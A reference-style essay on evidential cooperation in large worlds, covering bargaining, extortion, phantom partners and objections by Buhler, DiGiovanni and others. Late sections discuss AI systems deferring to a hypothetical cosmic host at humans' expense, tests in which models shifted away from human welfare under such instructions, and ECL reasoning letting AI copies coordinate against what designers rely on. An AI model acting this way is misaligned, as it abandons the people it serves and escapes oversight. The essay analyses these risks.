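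The earlier table shows why doing harm brings no advantage under this method, if we treat the payoffs as money. Suppose Player 2 moves first and is selfish. Player 1 could get 3 by being selfish too, but helping would produce a larger total of 7. Player 2 can therefore pay Player 1 enough to bring them up to 3 and keep the remaining 4. If Player 2 does harm instead, Player 1 can get at most −3 and will accept that, but the largest total is −1, so Player 2 keeps just 2. Player 2's best option is to be selfish and secure 4. Player 1 can also secure 4 by moving first, so they split the largest total of 8 equally and get 4 each, as they would if Player 2 had no way of doing harm.

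The ROSE value doesn't change when players gain the ability to destroy one another's utility whatever the others do. But a player can still profit from a threat that does harm only if the other side refuses to favor them. The profit depends on what the threat is worth to the person making it, not on how much it would hurt the victim. For instance, someone who finds a way to gain $10 by costing another person $100 can expect about $10 for not doing it. Some games also have several ROSE outcomes, so two agents who both use the method could still aim for different results.

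The method also requires players to know what each action is worth to everyone affected. An agent who uses it in ECL must still estimate others' values and hope that its partners have chosen the same method.

DiGiovanni describes another approach, safe Pareto improvements, which doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone better off, whatever strategies they started with. One is to adopt a surrogate goal. The suffering reducer might build a successor that objects slightly more to some harmless pattern than to suffering. Extorters would then threaten to create the pattern, and if the successor refused to give in, they would produce something harmless instead of suffering. The successor should concede exactly as much as the suffering reducer would have, so that the change doesn't make her more attractive to extort.

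Agents might not agree to such a change even when everyone would benefit. They may fear that others will demand more once conflict is less harmful, or they may prefer incompatible improvements. DiGiovanni reports conditions under which agents would individually choose the same improvement. One is that they can verify how the others would have responded to different commitments. Civilizations that never interact cannot verify this, so a surrogate goal would protect the suffering reducer only if distant extorters predicted that she had adopted it.

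## Giving up human value for partners who do not exist

An agent can also give up value for a phantom partner, who gets weight in the compromise although no agent exists who fits the description and could return the favor. An extorter whose threat is real will at least act differently if the victim gives in. If the suffering reducer builds a society of artists and scientists for distant art lovers who turn out to be phantoms, she has given up some relief of suffering without advancing any cooperator's goals.

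### How a supposed partner can be a phantom

Perhaps nobody holds the values she has in mind, or at least too few do to deserve noticeable weight, since somebody in a large enough multiverse probably holds almost any values one can describe. Oesterheld suggests paperclip maximization as an example of such rare values.

The values may also be common, but only among agents who don't cooperate or whose decisions have no connection with hers. Suppose that art lovers are everywhere but are all causal decision theorists. They would welcome her help, but her decision to give it is no evidence that they will help her. Many cases are less clear-cut, because correlation comes in degrees. Oesterheld suggests that two AI systems explicitly based on the same decision theory may correlate more than two humans do. If DiGiovanni is right to doubt that our decisions correlate with those of many agents with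 different values, most supposed partners are not real partners for this reason. The next section discusses that possibility.

Or she may be unable to affect anything they care about. Oesterheld's Namuhs, who care only about one another, are the clearest example, and their interest in decision theory makes them easy to mistake for ideal partners. Less extreme favoritism is no obstacle. A civilization that cares only about conscious beings, for example, cares what happens here if it counts humans or other animals as conscious.

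Oesterheld also describes civilizations of brilliant mathematicians who want interesting mathematics to be known somewhere, but see no value in the same theorem being discovered twice. They have probably already proved any theorem we could offer them. In another example, a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples rule separate universes. Each knows what the other wants, but steel is equally useful for making either, so each would lose as much by helping as the other would gain.

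A partner who can't repay us may still be real. In Oesterheld's donation ladder, players stand in a long line without knowing their positions. Each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next player. Nobody can repay the person who helped them. But if the players reason alike, a player who gives should expect that the player before her gave too, so giving is worth about $5 to her, compared with $2 for keeping.

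If the last player in the ladder gives, she gives up $2 for a partner who doesn't exist. Her choice is still reasonable, because she can't know that she is last, and her giving is evidence that the player before her gave. Likewise, an agent that helps a nonexistent partner by honest mistake still has evidence that others are helping it. But if its method of finding partners often fails, it should expect similar agents' help to miss real partners just as often. Suppose that each giver in the ladder has to guess the next player's account number, and that the money vanishes if the guess is wrong. If all the players choose alike, giving is worth $5 times the chance of guessing right, so it beats keeping $2 only if that chance is above 40%.

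### Near misses

If values are as fragile as Yudkowsky believes, an agent that gets one detail of a real partner's values wrong can end up serving a partner who does not exist. Oesterheld illustrates the two possibilities described earlier with imaginary maps of values. If values form separate clusters, a slightly wrong guess helps nobody, but if they fill a compact region, it helps someone whose values are close to the intended partner's.

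Suppose that a value system has ten features, and that help is worthless to its holders if the helper gets any of them wrong. An agent with an independent 90% chance of being right about each feature will get all ten right only 35% of the time. If values form isolated clusters, the other 65% of its attempts serve values that nobody holds. If values fill a compact region, most of those attempts still serve somebody. With thirty features, the chance of getting them all right falls to 4%.

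Nobody knows which map is more accurate. Oesterheld argues that history could have combined beliefs differently, and somewhere probably did, which favors the compact map. But this argument only justifies filling gaps between values that some civilization could plausibly develop.

Oesterheld thinks that distant cooperators have an easier task than people trying to load human values into an AI. One reason is that it doesn't matter which cooperators they help. Another is that someone who accepts ECL already has a reason to care about others' values and only lacks knowledge of them, whereas an AI might understand human values perfectly and still not care about them. He adds that the fragility claim is vague, because it doesn't specify how accurate a copy of someone's values has to be.

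AI designers have a large advantage, though, because they can ask people what they want and find out whether they like the result, while a cooperator in ECL has no contact with the agents it is trying to help.

### What phantoms cost

In an example made up for this reference, humanity has a billion units of resources and no real partners, but gives phantoms half the weight in its compromise. The table shows how much human value humanity gives up, compared with keeping everything, when that weight goes to one phantom and when it is split equally among ten.

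| Returns to resources | Loss with one phantom | Loss with ten phantoms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% if the phantom's weight is just above half | 0% |
| Square-root | 29% | 5% |
| Logarithmic | 3% | 3% |

With square-root or logarithmic returns, half the resources go to a single phantom partner. The loss is small under logarithmic returns because the second half-billion units add little to what the first half-billion achieve. With linear returns, all the resources go to the value system with the largest weight.

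Dividing the same weight among ten nonexistent partners makes each a weak competitor. Unless returns are logarithmic, humanity would therefore lose more from one detailed, confident mistake than from many vague ones.

Giving weight to phantoms can also eliminate the gains from trade with real partners. In the earlier case of two equally common types with square-root returns, cooperation raises the value each type achieves by 41%. If everyone also gives one phantom the same weight as each real type, the gain drops to 15%. With two such phantoms it disappears, and with three, both types are worse off than if they had never cooperated.

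### Why a wide search turns up phantoms

An agent looking for partners will favor those it seems able to help most. This exposes it to a problem that *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes for decisions in general. When estimates contain random errors, the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one with a large positive error. The chosen option therefore tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate was biased.

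The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example in which three options are all worth zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for ten options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the figure at around 2 for thirty.

Helping a phantom is worth zero, so any positive estimate of its value is an error. Suppose the agent compares some number of phantoms with one real partner, worth 2 on the same scale. The real partner gets the highest estimate about 66% of the time against ten phantoms, 32% against a hundred, and 12% against a thousand. Thinking of more candidates makes the agent more likely to choose a phantom unless its estimates also improve. The danger is smaller when a real partner is worth much more than the other options. In a correction to their original simulations,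 Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

Candidates that the agent knows little about are especially risky. The blogger titotal shows in *The best cause will disappoint you* that a more uncertain option can rank above a better one because the errors in estimating it are larger. An agent may therefore prefer a civilization it can barely imagine to a more likely partner that it understands fairly well.

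Smith and Winkler recommend a remedy they call disciplined skepticism. The agent starts with a prior and moves each estimate toward it, moving less reliable estimates further. Suppose the agent expects a typical candidate to be worth zero, and true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the true values and the estimation errors both follow bell curves, the agent should multiply each estimate by 1/(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the error. A well-understood candidate with an estimate of 2 and an *s* of 1 ends up at 1, while an obscure one with an estimate of 4 and an *s* of 3 ends up at 0.4.

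In ordinary decisions, people can learn from repeated disappointment how skeptical to be. An agent that helps partners who do not exist never learns that its help was wasted, so it can't tell from experience whether its prior for their existence was too high.

### Small chances of enormous populations

Partners who are very unlikely to exist can still seem important if there would be an enormous number of them. Suppose an agent is almost certain that nobody holds a particular value system, but gives a one-in-a-million chance to a theory that the universe contains ten million times as many correlated agents as the agent would otherwise expect, and that half of them hold those values.

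If an agent averages the value system's share of the population over both possibilities, the result is 0.00005%. If it instead calculates the expected number of agents who hold each value system, the improbable universe contributes ten times as many agents as the ordinary one, so the doubtful value system makes up 45% of the total. An agent who uses that 45% as a weight will devote a large part of its resources to partners who almost certainly don't exist.

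Counting expected numbers has some justification, because if values are additive across universes, more is at stake in a larger multiverse. Treutlein's formula avoids the issue by taking the number of players as given, but a real agent doesn't know how large the multiverse is.

Refusing to act on tiny probabilities also has drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value risky prospects is at least one of reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, an agent should give up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Under a timid theory, it should pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. An agent that limits how much it gives to improbable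 partners will sometimes neglect real ones with a great deal to offer.

### Building the compromise into an AI

Someone who gives too much weight to a partner who does not exist can later change her mind, but if the same mistake shapes the goals of an AI system that controls most of humanity's resources, correcting it may be impossible. Oesterheld considers two ways an AI might come to cooperate with distant civilizations.

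The AI's designers could build in the compromise directly. The AI would look for superrational cooperators in its own model of the multiverse, then infer and combine their goals. Oesterheld thinks this would be about as hard to specify as extracting and combining human goals. But he warns that if ECL doesn't work, an AI that cares directly about alien values is much worse than one that has only ours.

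The designers could instead give the AI human values and a sound decision theory, and let it work out any compromise for itself. This protects against some of their mistakes. For example, if the AI later found that no other agents exist, it could stop spending resources on them. Oesterheld tentatively concludes that the AI's original values would still matter, since they help determine the compromise. If *m* equally powerful civilizations each build such an AI, each civilization has a 1/*m* influence on the values that all *m* AIs promote.

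*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposes a fallback in case nobody works out how to give an AI human values. The AI's designers would instead give it the goal of deferring to AI systems elsewhere in the multiverse, hoping that some of them care about beings like us. For instance, the AI might do what it thinks those systems would tell it to do if they could see its situation.

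Another version relies on acausal trade. The designers give the AI a slight desire for something that alien AI systems can provide very cheaply, such as a particular small data file in each of their regions. Bostrom calls such a file a "cookie". The aliens would make cookies in exchange for some influence over what our AI does. Apart from a negligible extra term, its utility when its main goal has a positive value is

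U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

Here U₁ measures success at its main goal, U₂ is the fraction of alien AI systems that make a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter.

Suppose the designers fail, and U₁ is the number of paperclips. The AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies, and γ is 0.1. Persuading another 1% of the alien systems to make cookies raises U by about 0.1%, so the AI would trade up to 10⁸ galaxies for it. (Bostrom writes 10⁹, which doesn't match his formula.) He then assumes that the aliens capture only 1% of this surplus, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence within that group. Humans would still get about a hundred galaxies.

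If the aliens do not exist, humans lose almost nothing from this fallback, because the AI would otherwise have used the galaxies for paperclips. Humans lose more if the designers succeed and the AI's main goal is human welfare, but with γ at 0.1, the AI would never give up more than about 9% of what it could achieve for that goal.

Bostrom argues that such dilution is tolerable if human values are easy to satisfy with a small part of the available resources. In a later draft, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he observes that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Someone whose values have linear returns would be indifferent between the two. Bostrom accepts that the case for dilution is weaker for such values, which include the utilitarian goal of creating as much happiness as possible. He also points out that less human value is lost if one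 structure can serve several values at once.

An AI that defers to others must decide whom to count. If it gives every alien AI system an equal say, a system can gain influence by copying itself. Bostrom therefore suggests counting only those that arose independently. Selecting the ones with human-like origins is harder. The designers might specify a cookie that encodes human DNA, so that only an AI whose makers shared our DNA could produce it. In a small universe there would probably be no such AI. In a vast one, so many species would do this that aliens could encode almost any plausible genome and find some AI that wanted it.

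### Deferring to a cosmic host

In the 2024 draft, Bostrom goes further and says there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more powerful entities whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. It might include advanced civilizations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He argues that we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to respect its norms and to build superintelligent AI that does so. We should not insist on our own view of how much say each civilization deserves, since the host's norms might differ on this.

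On Bostrom's account, we can leave much of the guesswork about the norms to the AI, which would be better at it than humans. In the extreme case, an AI aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred this. That limits the harm such an AI could do to the host, but it doesn't protect humans. If the host doesn't exist, humans could lose a useful AI because of a preference that nobody has.

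*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply from early 2026, breaks Bostrom's case into five assumptions. Rationality must be a useful way to think about alien minds, some civilizations must be able to coordinate at a large scale, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos. Those preferences must also give us reasons to act, and an AI must be able to discover them. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three.

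According to the reply, reasoning and simulations alone probably could not show whether a host exists, and an AI might need astronomical evidence. The reply adds that civilizations may not have formed any agreement yet. One of its proposals is to give cosmic norms a small weight at first and more as evidence accumulates.

Early tests described in the reply show that an assumption about the host can change an AI's behavior. Language models drafted two sets of principles, one assuming a 10% chance that a host and its norms exist, and the other a 90% chance. The second set gave much less weight to human welfare. Other models then answered 30 moral dilemmas while following these principles. Gemini 3 Pro changed its answers most readily, while Claude Opus 4.5 continued to favor human welfare and GPT-5.1 generally prioritized reducing suffering. The models that changed their answers had received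 no new evidence about the cosmos, so an AI could defer to a host that does not exist just because someone wrote a confident guess into its instructions.

### Deciding now or leaving it to the AI

Suppose humanity thinks there is a 50% chance that its partners exist. If they do, they are as numerous as agents with human values, face the same uncertainty, and decide exactly as humanity does. If value grows with the square root of resources, permanently dividing resources equally with them raises the expected value for human goals by 6%. Giving them only 20% raises it by 12%, the most possible without learning more. If an AI could determine with certainty whether the partners exist before anyone had to decide, the expected gain would be 21%. If its answer were right 80% of the time and it allowed for this, the gain would be 15%.

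An AI that permanently gives half its resources to partners who don't exist loses 29% of what it could have achieved here, and so does an AI that can never cooperate with partners who are real. This is a reason to leave the decision open, provided that the AI can learn something humans can't. Treutlein lists it as an open question whether humans can make useful progress on what distant cooperators value and, if not, whether superintelligent AI could. Greater intelligence would help an AI draw conclusions from evolution, psychology and physics, but the AI still couldn't observe any of these civilizations.

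Waiting for more information can also destroy the reason to cooperate. If the players in Oesterheld's donation ladder know their positions, the first player knows that no one can donate to her, so she keeps her $2. The second player foresees this and keeps hers too, and the same reasoning can lead every later player to do the same. An AI that learns too much about its own position might similarly conclude that nobody can help it. Oesterheld's solution is for agents to follow the policy they would have committed to before learning their positions. An AI could then study what others want and keep cooperating even if it discovered that it was first in line.

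Giving an AI a decision theory that supports ECL has risks of its own. Treutlein warns that promoting ECL could make other dangers from advanced AI worse, and cites Xu and Hubinger (2021). *Open Problems in Myopia* discusses AI systems that care only about the immediate result of each task. Such a system would never do worse now to make a later task easier, which is one reason to hope it would be safe. But if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its other copies will choose, it may accept a small loss now, expecting later copies to do the same for it. The reasoning that lets an AI cooperate with distant civilizations could therefore also let its copies work together when their designers are relying on them not to.

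## Whether ignorance of others' values justifies acting on one's own alone

The suffering reducer could avoid phantom partners by deciding that she knows too little about art lovers, or anyone else out there, to give their values any weight. At the end of his paper, Oesterheld considers the objection that we will never be certain enough of how common any other value system is, so in practice we should serve only our own values.

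### How common are one's own values?

Oesterheld answers that we don't know how common our own value system is either. If the case for ECL is sound, an agent serves its own values best by maximizing the compromise utility function in its own part of the multiverse, even if it is unsure of the weights. So the objection has to be that only the agent's own values are certain to belong in the compromise, and that all others are too doubtful to contribute much.

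He grants this could be true. Someone from a planet where everyone had the same values would be right to give little weight to any other particular value system, even if she believed others existed. But people on Earth want many different things. Whatever you value, some other value systems are probably about as common here, and you have no reason to assume yours is more common elsewhere.

This is a good reply to the objection as worded, because uncertainty about how common a value system is doesn't by itself reduce its weight. Suppose the suffering reducer thinks that art lovers make up either none of the correlated agents or 40% of them, with equal probability. Their expected share is 20%, so she should act as she would if she knew it was 20%.

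Uncertainty about what the others want is a more serious problem. The variety of values on Earth is evidence that one's own values aren't special, but, as Oesterheld acknowledges, it doesn't show which other values are common elsewhere. The earlier agent, who distinguishes ten value systems and knows only its own case, expects its own system to have 2/11 of the population and each of the others 1/11. The table shows how much this agent should spend on its own values if it knows what the other nine systems require, and if it can only narrow each of them down to a hundred equally likely versions, where helping a wrong version is worth nothing.

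| Returns to resources | The agent knows what the others want | Each other system has 100 possible versions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 100% |
| Square-root | 31% | 98% |
| Logarithmic | 18% | 18% |

The other nine value systems have 82% of the weight in every case. With linear returns, the agent still serves only its own values, because no single other system outweighs them. With square-root returns, it serves its own values almost exclusively once it can't identify the others. Acting on one's own values alone, as the objection advises, can therefore be right for some agents even if Oesterheld is right that their own values have no privileged position.

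The table assumes that the agent can do as much for one value system as for any other. The suffering reducer can do a hundred times as much for others, but even then serving them isn't always better than serving her own values. In the linear case with a hundred versions, acting on her best guess about someone else's values would be worth half as much as serving her own.

### Buhler's argument for changing nothing

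Oesterheld replies by treating the people around us as a rough guide to agents elsewhere. But the compromise includes only agents whose decisions correlate with one's own, and they may be a very unusual group.

Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil, in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, call ECL potentially a crucial consideration for anyone trying to do good. Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that it shouldn't change which problems people choose to work on ("cause prioritization"). He wrote the essay in June 2023 and edited it only lightly before posting it; LessWrong's list of posts on ECL gives the posting date as 6 October 2025. He warns that the essay may no longer reflect his views, and that he probably stated them more strongly than he held them.

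Buhler accepts that people should take part in ECL in theory. He argues that this changes what someone does only if a non-trivial number of correlated agents have values different from hers. She must also be able to find out what those values are and how common each is, or at least derive some useful rules of thumb, and know which actions would serve the compromise better than pursuing her own goals. He mainly disputes that she can find out the values.

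Buhler's argument starts from what it takes for two agents' decisions to be correlated, or "entangled" as he puts it. The agents need compatible decision theories, they must have seen compatible evidence, and they must process information so similarly that the same inputs would lead them to the same beliefs about whether they are correlated. Buhler thinks people underestimate how contrived this combination is. For example, a human called Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it, so even two versions of Alice on different days may not be correlated.

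If correlation is this fragile, Buhler argues, it most likely comes from a shared origin, such as similar genes, experiences or mental architecture, rather than from unrelated minds converging. He suggests that Alice after lunch is more likely to be correlated with Alice before lunch than with a random superrational stranger from elsewhere in the multiverse. Similarly, two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor. But the genes and experiences that shape how agents decide also shape what they want, so the agents correlated with Alice will tend to share her values and won't be a representative sample of cooperators.

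Alice might set aside the agents who share her values and consider only the rest. Buhler replies that these agents, too, must have become correlated with her by one of a few narrow paths. It would be surprising if superrational agents of every other kind were equally likely to take those paths. To learn which kinds of agents take them, she would need simulations accurate enough to track tiny accidents of history, and these could use more resources than she would gain from trade. He also doesn't see how she could estimate how many correlated agents have values different from hers.

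He concludes that Alice should begin with a "no-big-deal prior". She should assume that she best serves the compromise by doing what she would have done anyway, until she gets strong evidence to the contrary. If she acts on poor guesses instead, she is more likely to be a "sucker", who gives and gets nothing back, than to gain from trade.

### How far the argument reaches

The lunch example shows that a near-copy is more likely than a stranger to be correlated with Alice. Buhler needs the further claim that most agents correlated with her are near-copies, which doesn't follow because there may be far more strangers. Suppose half of Alice's near-copies are correlated with her but only one in a million strangers is. If there are a billion strangers for every near-copy, correlated strangers outnumber correlated near-copies by 2,000 to 1.

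The comparison with animals has a similar weakness, because animals on Earth have common ancestors and agents in unconnected universes don't. For those agents, "shared origin" can only mean that similar genes or experiences arose separately, which is rarer the more detailed the similarity has to be. Branches of the Everett multiverse are an exception, because they share a past from before they split.

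These points don't show that Buhler is wrong. If the chance that a stranger is correlated with Alice is zero, or one in a trillion trillion, near-copies could still dominate. Nobody has good estimates of either number.

Buhler also treats correlation as all or nothing, for simplicity, which makes moods look more destructive than they are. Suppose that on any given day Alice follows her considered reasoning with probability 0.6, and otherwise her mood makes her choice a coin toss. If we think her reasoning is equally likely to favor cooperation or defection, the chance that she cooperates on another day is 68% if we see her cooperate and 32% if we see her defect. That is a difference of 36 percentage points, and 13 were enough to justify cooperation in the donation game with twenty players.

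A commenter on Buhler's earlier work questioned whether agents need to process information alike. Suppose Alice and Bob reach the same beliefs by completely different routes, use the same decision theory, and correctly believe all this about each other. The commenter thinks they should still cooperate. Buhler answered that believing in a correlation doesn't create one. If Bob were a simple program that always cooperates, Alice might cooperate because she believes her choice is linked to his, but he would cooperate even if she defected. The disagreement is partly about whether correlation is a fact about two agents or a feature of one agent's beliefs, as in the earlier discussion of Alice's untested predictions about Bob.

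Being a probable sucker isn't always a reason to refuse, because the size of the possible gain matters as well as its probability. If the suffering reducer gives up 1 unit to provide 100, and agents like her have the same opportunities and guess equally well, she breaks even when one guess in a hundred is right. This assumes that art lovers are as common as suffering reducers and as strongly correlated with her. Buhler doubts that Alice will find opportunities this obvious.

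### If correlation depends on values

The forum writer Tobias Baumann, whom Buhler credits with a similar argument, states the connection between reasoning and values more carefully. He claims that an agent who reasons almost exactly as I do, because of similar genes, experiences and reading, probably also wants something close to what I want. He doesn't claim that people who reason in a certain way generally have certain values, and superrational reasoners as a group could want very different things. If he is right, the compromise among agents correlated with me would be closer to my values than a compromise among all cooperators.

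DiGiovanni, whose work Buhler considers a better version of his own case, also concludes that ECL may give humans no practical guidance. He sketches a model of decision-making in which an agent should plausibly expect to be much more correlated with agents who share its values than with those who don't. He thinks his doubts also apply to early AI systems, and probably to advanced superintelligences.

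Oesterheld argues instead that agents with different values can be correlated in their decision whether to cooperate, since the same decision theory can serve almost any goal. He accepts that if we were correlated only with agents who share our values, we would have no reason to compromise with anyone else. We could still gain from coordinating with agents like ourselves, for example by dividing up theorems that we all want someone to prove once.

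Both positions can be partly right. An agent's decision to cooperate may depend both on abstract reasoning that art lovers and suffering reducers share and on how attractive the available trades look by the agent's own values. A suffering reducer's decision would then correlate more strongly with other suffering reducers' decisions than with art lovers' decisions, but it would still correlate with the latter to some extent.

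Treutlein's formula compares the sacrifices of an agent's own type with the help from other types, so a stronger correlation with one's own type increases the losses from cooperation relative to the gains. In the earlier example, a type gains 2 units from each cooperator of the other type and loses 1 unit from each cooperator of its own. If the types are equally common, cooperation stops being beneficial once the correlation within a type is more than twice as strong as the correlation between types. For the suffering reducer and the art lovers, who can each provide 100 units by giving up 1, this threshold is a hundred times as strong.

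If agents can divide their resources as they like, a stronger correlation with their own type has the same effect as that type being more common. Suppose two types are equally common, but agents are nine times as strongly correlated with their own type as with the other. They should then act like the agents in the earlier table who thought that 90% of others shared their type, giving the other type about 1% of their resources with square-root returns and about 10% with logarithmic returns. These allocations would be correct here, although they were a mistake for the earlier agents, who based them on projection.

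A larger universe doesn't change these proportions, because it contains more correlated agents who share the agent's values as well as more who don't. Buhler notes that the gains could still be fairly large if the number of correlated agents is enormous or infinite, even if only a tiny fraction of them have different values. This is true of the total gain, but what the agent could achieve with those who share its values grows just as fast, so the gain remains small by comparison.

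"Much more correlated" could therefore mean that nearly all trade disappears or that only the less favorable trades do. Nobody has even the rough estimate of the ratio needed to decide between these two possibilities.

### What proponents reply

ECL's proponents had answered several related worries before Buhler's essay appeared. One worry is that our correlation with any one distant agent is tiny. *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a forum post from February 2024, gives the same reply as Oesterheld, that the number of agents is enormous. It adds that the chances of being correlated with different agents must be reasonably independent.

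This answers the claim that we have too few correlated agents, but not the claim that they share our values. On the second claim, the FAQ suggests that even a narrow set of correlated agents might have values roughly representative of a larger group that is easier to study, such as all civilizations that evolved, along with their digital descendants. Buhler rejects this premise, which the FAQ offers as a possibility without arguing for it at length.

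The FAQ also points out that correlation may not run equally in both directions, which makes the relevant group harder to identify. Suppose Alice's decision influences Bob's in the evidential sense, Bob's influences Charlie's, and Charlie's influences Alice's. The FAQ tentatively suggests that Alice should help Charlie. If everyone helps whoever influences them, Bob will help Alice, and her decision to follow this rule is evidence that Bob follows it too. So Alice needs to know what Charlie wants, although her decision is more direct evidence about Bob.

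Another reply concerns cluelessness, the worry that our actions have so many unpredictable effects that we can't tell whether they do more good than harm. The FAQ argues that in a large universe, our decisions correlate unpredictably with distant events whether or not we take part in ECL, so ignoring ECL doesn't avoid the problem. That is a fair answer to worries about unintended side effects, but Buhler objects that we can't predict even the intended benefit of helping others, whereas we have at least some idea of how to promote our own values.

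The most promising reply is that agents with different values may still make correlated choices in an abstract decision. The FAQ proposes a commitment to do one's best from now on for the combined values of the agents one cooperates with. Agents with very different options might all consider this commitment for the same reasons. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden makes the related suggestion of following a general procedure for choosing policies. The procedure recommends departing from one's own goals only when one expects to benefit from doing so, and divides the gains fairly. Because the argument for adopting it isn't specific to anyone's situation, Finnveden finds it plausible that agents in quite different situations face much the same choice.

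A commenter on the FAQ doubts that humans can make such a commitment. Intending to help a broad range of values doesn't ensure that one's future self will do it. When the opportunity comes, the future self will decide knowing the details, and that decision will be evidence mainly about agents in similar concrete situations. People could try cruder ways to bind themselves, such as immersing themselves in communities with different values, but the more specific such a step is, the fewer distant agents face the same choice. The commenter would also be wary of irreversibly changing their values because of an argument they might later reject.

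If abstract commitments work, they mostly weaken the claim that correlated agents share our values. They don't refute the other half of Buhler's argument, because an agent who has sincerely promised to serve everyone's values may still not know what those values are.

### Sharing one's values or being unpredictable

In Buhler's summary, a human's correlated agents either roughly share that person's values or have values that are very hard to predict. Both possibilities seem to favor carrying on as before, but they imply different compromise utility functions. If correlated agents share one's values, the compromise is one's own utility function, and acting on it gives up nothing. If their values are unpredictable, the compromise differs from one's own utility function, and an agent who serves only its own values misses gains that it doesn't know how to get.

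The next table illustrates the difference with square-root returns. It shows how far an agent could raise the compromise above the level reached when the agent serves only its own values. Any remaining weight in the compromise goes to one other value system, which could be any of a hundred equally likely versions.

| True weight of the agent's own values | Gain if the agent must guess the version | Gain if the agent knows the version |
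|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 41% |

An agent that has to guess what the others want loses very little in every row by acting on its own values, so it has little reason to care which explanation is right. The explanation matters a great deal to an agent that knows what the others want. It can gain 41% by compromising in the last row, but nothing in the first, however much it learns.

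If correlated agents share our values, research into alien values is pointless for the purposes of ECL, and a much better informed successor should act on its own values for the same reason we do. If we act on our own values only because we don't know what correlated agents value, doing so is a stopgap. We would then have a reason to find out more, and to avoid using up or permanently committing resources that a better informed successor could use for trade. Buhler's no-big-deal prior fits both cases today, but only in the first should we still hold it once we have good evidence about what correlated agents want.

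DiGiovanni's doubts seem to be mainly about correlation, since he thinks they probably apply to advanced superintelligences too. Such systems would presumably know far more than humans about what evolution tends to produce, which should weaken doubts based only on ignorance, but doubts about correlation could remain however much they knew.

Buhler's case for fragile correlation might be weaker for a superintelligence, though, because it relies heavily on human moods and muddled thinking. A more capable agent would be steadier, and if good methods of reasoning are similar everywhere, agents with unrelated origins could meet his conditions without sharing values. The agents correlated with a superintelligence might then be much more varied than those correlated with Alice. Humans therefore can't judge how fragile correlation is for such an agent from how erratic they are themselves.

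Learning more can also remove the reason to cooperate. If an agent discovers what the others will do, and not only what they want, its own choice gives it less evidence about theirs, as when a player hears from the postal worker that eighteen of the others will defect. The FAQ therefore suggests that some commitments may have to come early, before our influence declines. Such a commitment would achieve nothing if correlated agents share our values, but if their values differ and are unknown, we would have to commit before knowing whom to help, so the commitment would have to leave the choice of beneficiaries open.

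## Which ways of cooperating withstand wrong estimates

An agent that commits before it knows whom to help needs a policy that does some good even if the agent guesses badly. Writers on ECL and on bargaining have suggested several. These policies differ in how much the agent must know and in how well they withstand projection, overrated simple values, overrated extorters and phantom partners.

### Helping only when it is cheap

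The most cautious policy is to help others only when they gain far more than the agent gives up. In Oesterheld's 100-to-1 example, the suffering reducer only needs to know that the others' true weight is more than a hundredth of her own.

Projection alone is unlikely to mislead her. Even if she believed that 99% of correlated agents were suffering reducers, and weighted values by how many agents hold them, the art lovers' values would get 1/99 the weight of her own and she would still help. But she has to account for all her doubts together. Suppose art lovers are half as common as suffering reducers, there is a 20% chance that they cooperate, and a 20% chance that she has understood what they want. Their effective weight is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 of hers, which is still enough. If there is also only a 25% chance that she can affect anything they care about, it falls to 0.005, and she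 should go back to reducing suffering.

The figure of 100 is an estimate. If she searches widely for opportunities, she will tend to have overestimated the ones that pass the test, so she should demand a larger margin where she knows less. An extorter could also exploit the test by threatening to harm third parties by 100 units unless she gives up 1. She can prevent this by measuring benefits against what would have happened without the threat.

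Gloor considers a rule of this kind easy to follow and unlikely to go wrong, but vague and far from achieving the largest possible gains. The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly returns diminish. For two equally common types with square-root returns, full cooperation raises what each type achieves by 41%. If each type helps the other only while the last unit of resources does at least three times as much good for the other's values as it would for the helper's own, the gain is 26%. It falls to 9% if the requirement is tenfold and to 1% if it is hundredfold. With logarithmic returns and a billion units each, the gain is 78% even under the hundredfold requirement, compared with 93% from full cooperation.

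### Backing what many agents want

To favor widely shared concerns, we need to know which concerns are shared, but not who holds them. Oesterheld thinks we know enough to begin. Extraterrestrials will mostly care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States, but many probably care about satisfying the preferences of at least some other agents. Value systems also overlap more in what to avoid than in what to build, since premature death, suffering and war are bad according to almost all of them.

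The policy tolerates some error about how many agents share a concern. In the earlier example of ten civilizations, switching to the shared concern still raises the total from 10 to 12 if only six hold it, although the other four get nothing. Phantoms also matter less, because a concern with many real supporters doesn't depend on any one of them. An extorter with unusual demands gets little weight.

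The policy does not protect against projection or a preference for simple values, since both can make a concern look more universal than it is. It also neglects values that few agents share. Gloor tentatively suggests that working on shared priorities leaves less room for superrationalizing than looking for the rare value system one is unusually well placed to help. He calls this bad news for value systems that gain little from shared priorities.

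### Helping a civilization chosen at random

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden models an agent that can benefit either its own values by *x* units or a random distant civilization's values by 1 unit, without knowing which civilization it would help. For example, people might try to ensure that an AI system with the wrong goals is at least not spiteful toward other civilizations.

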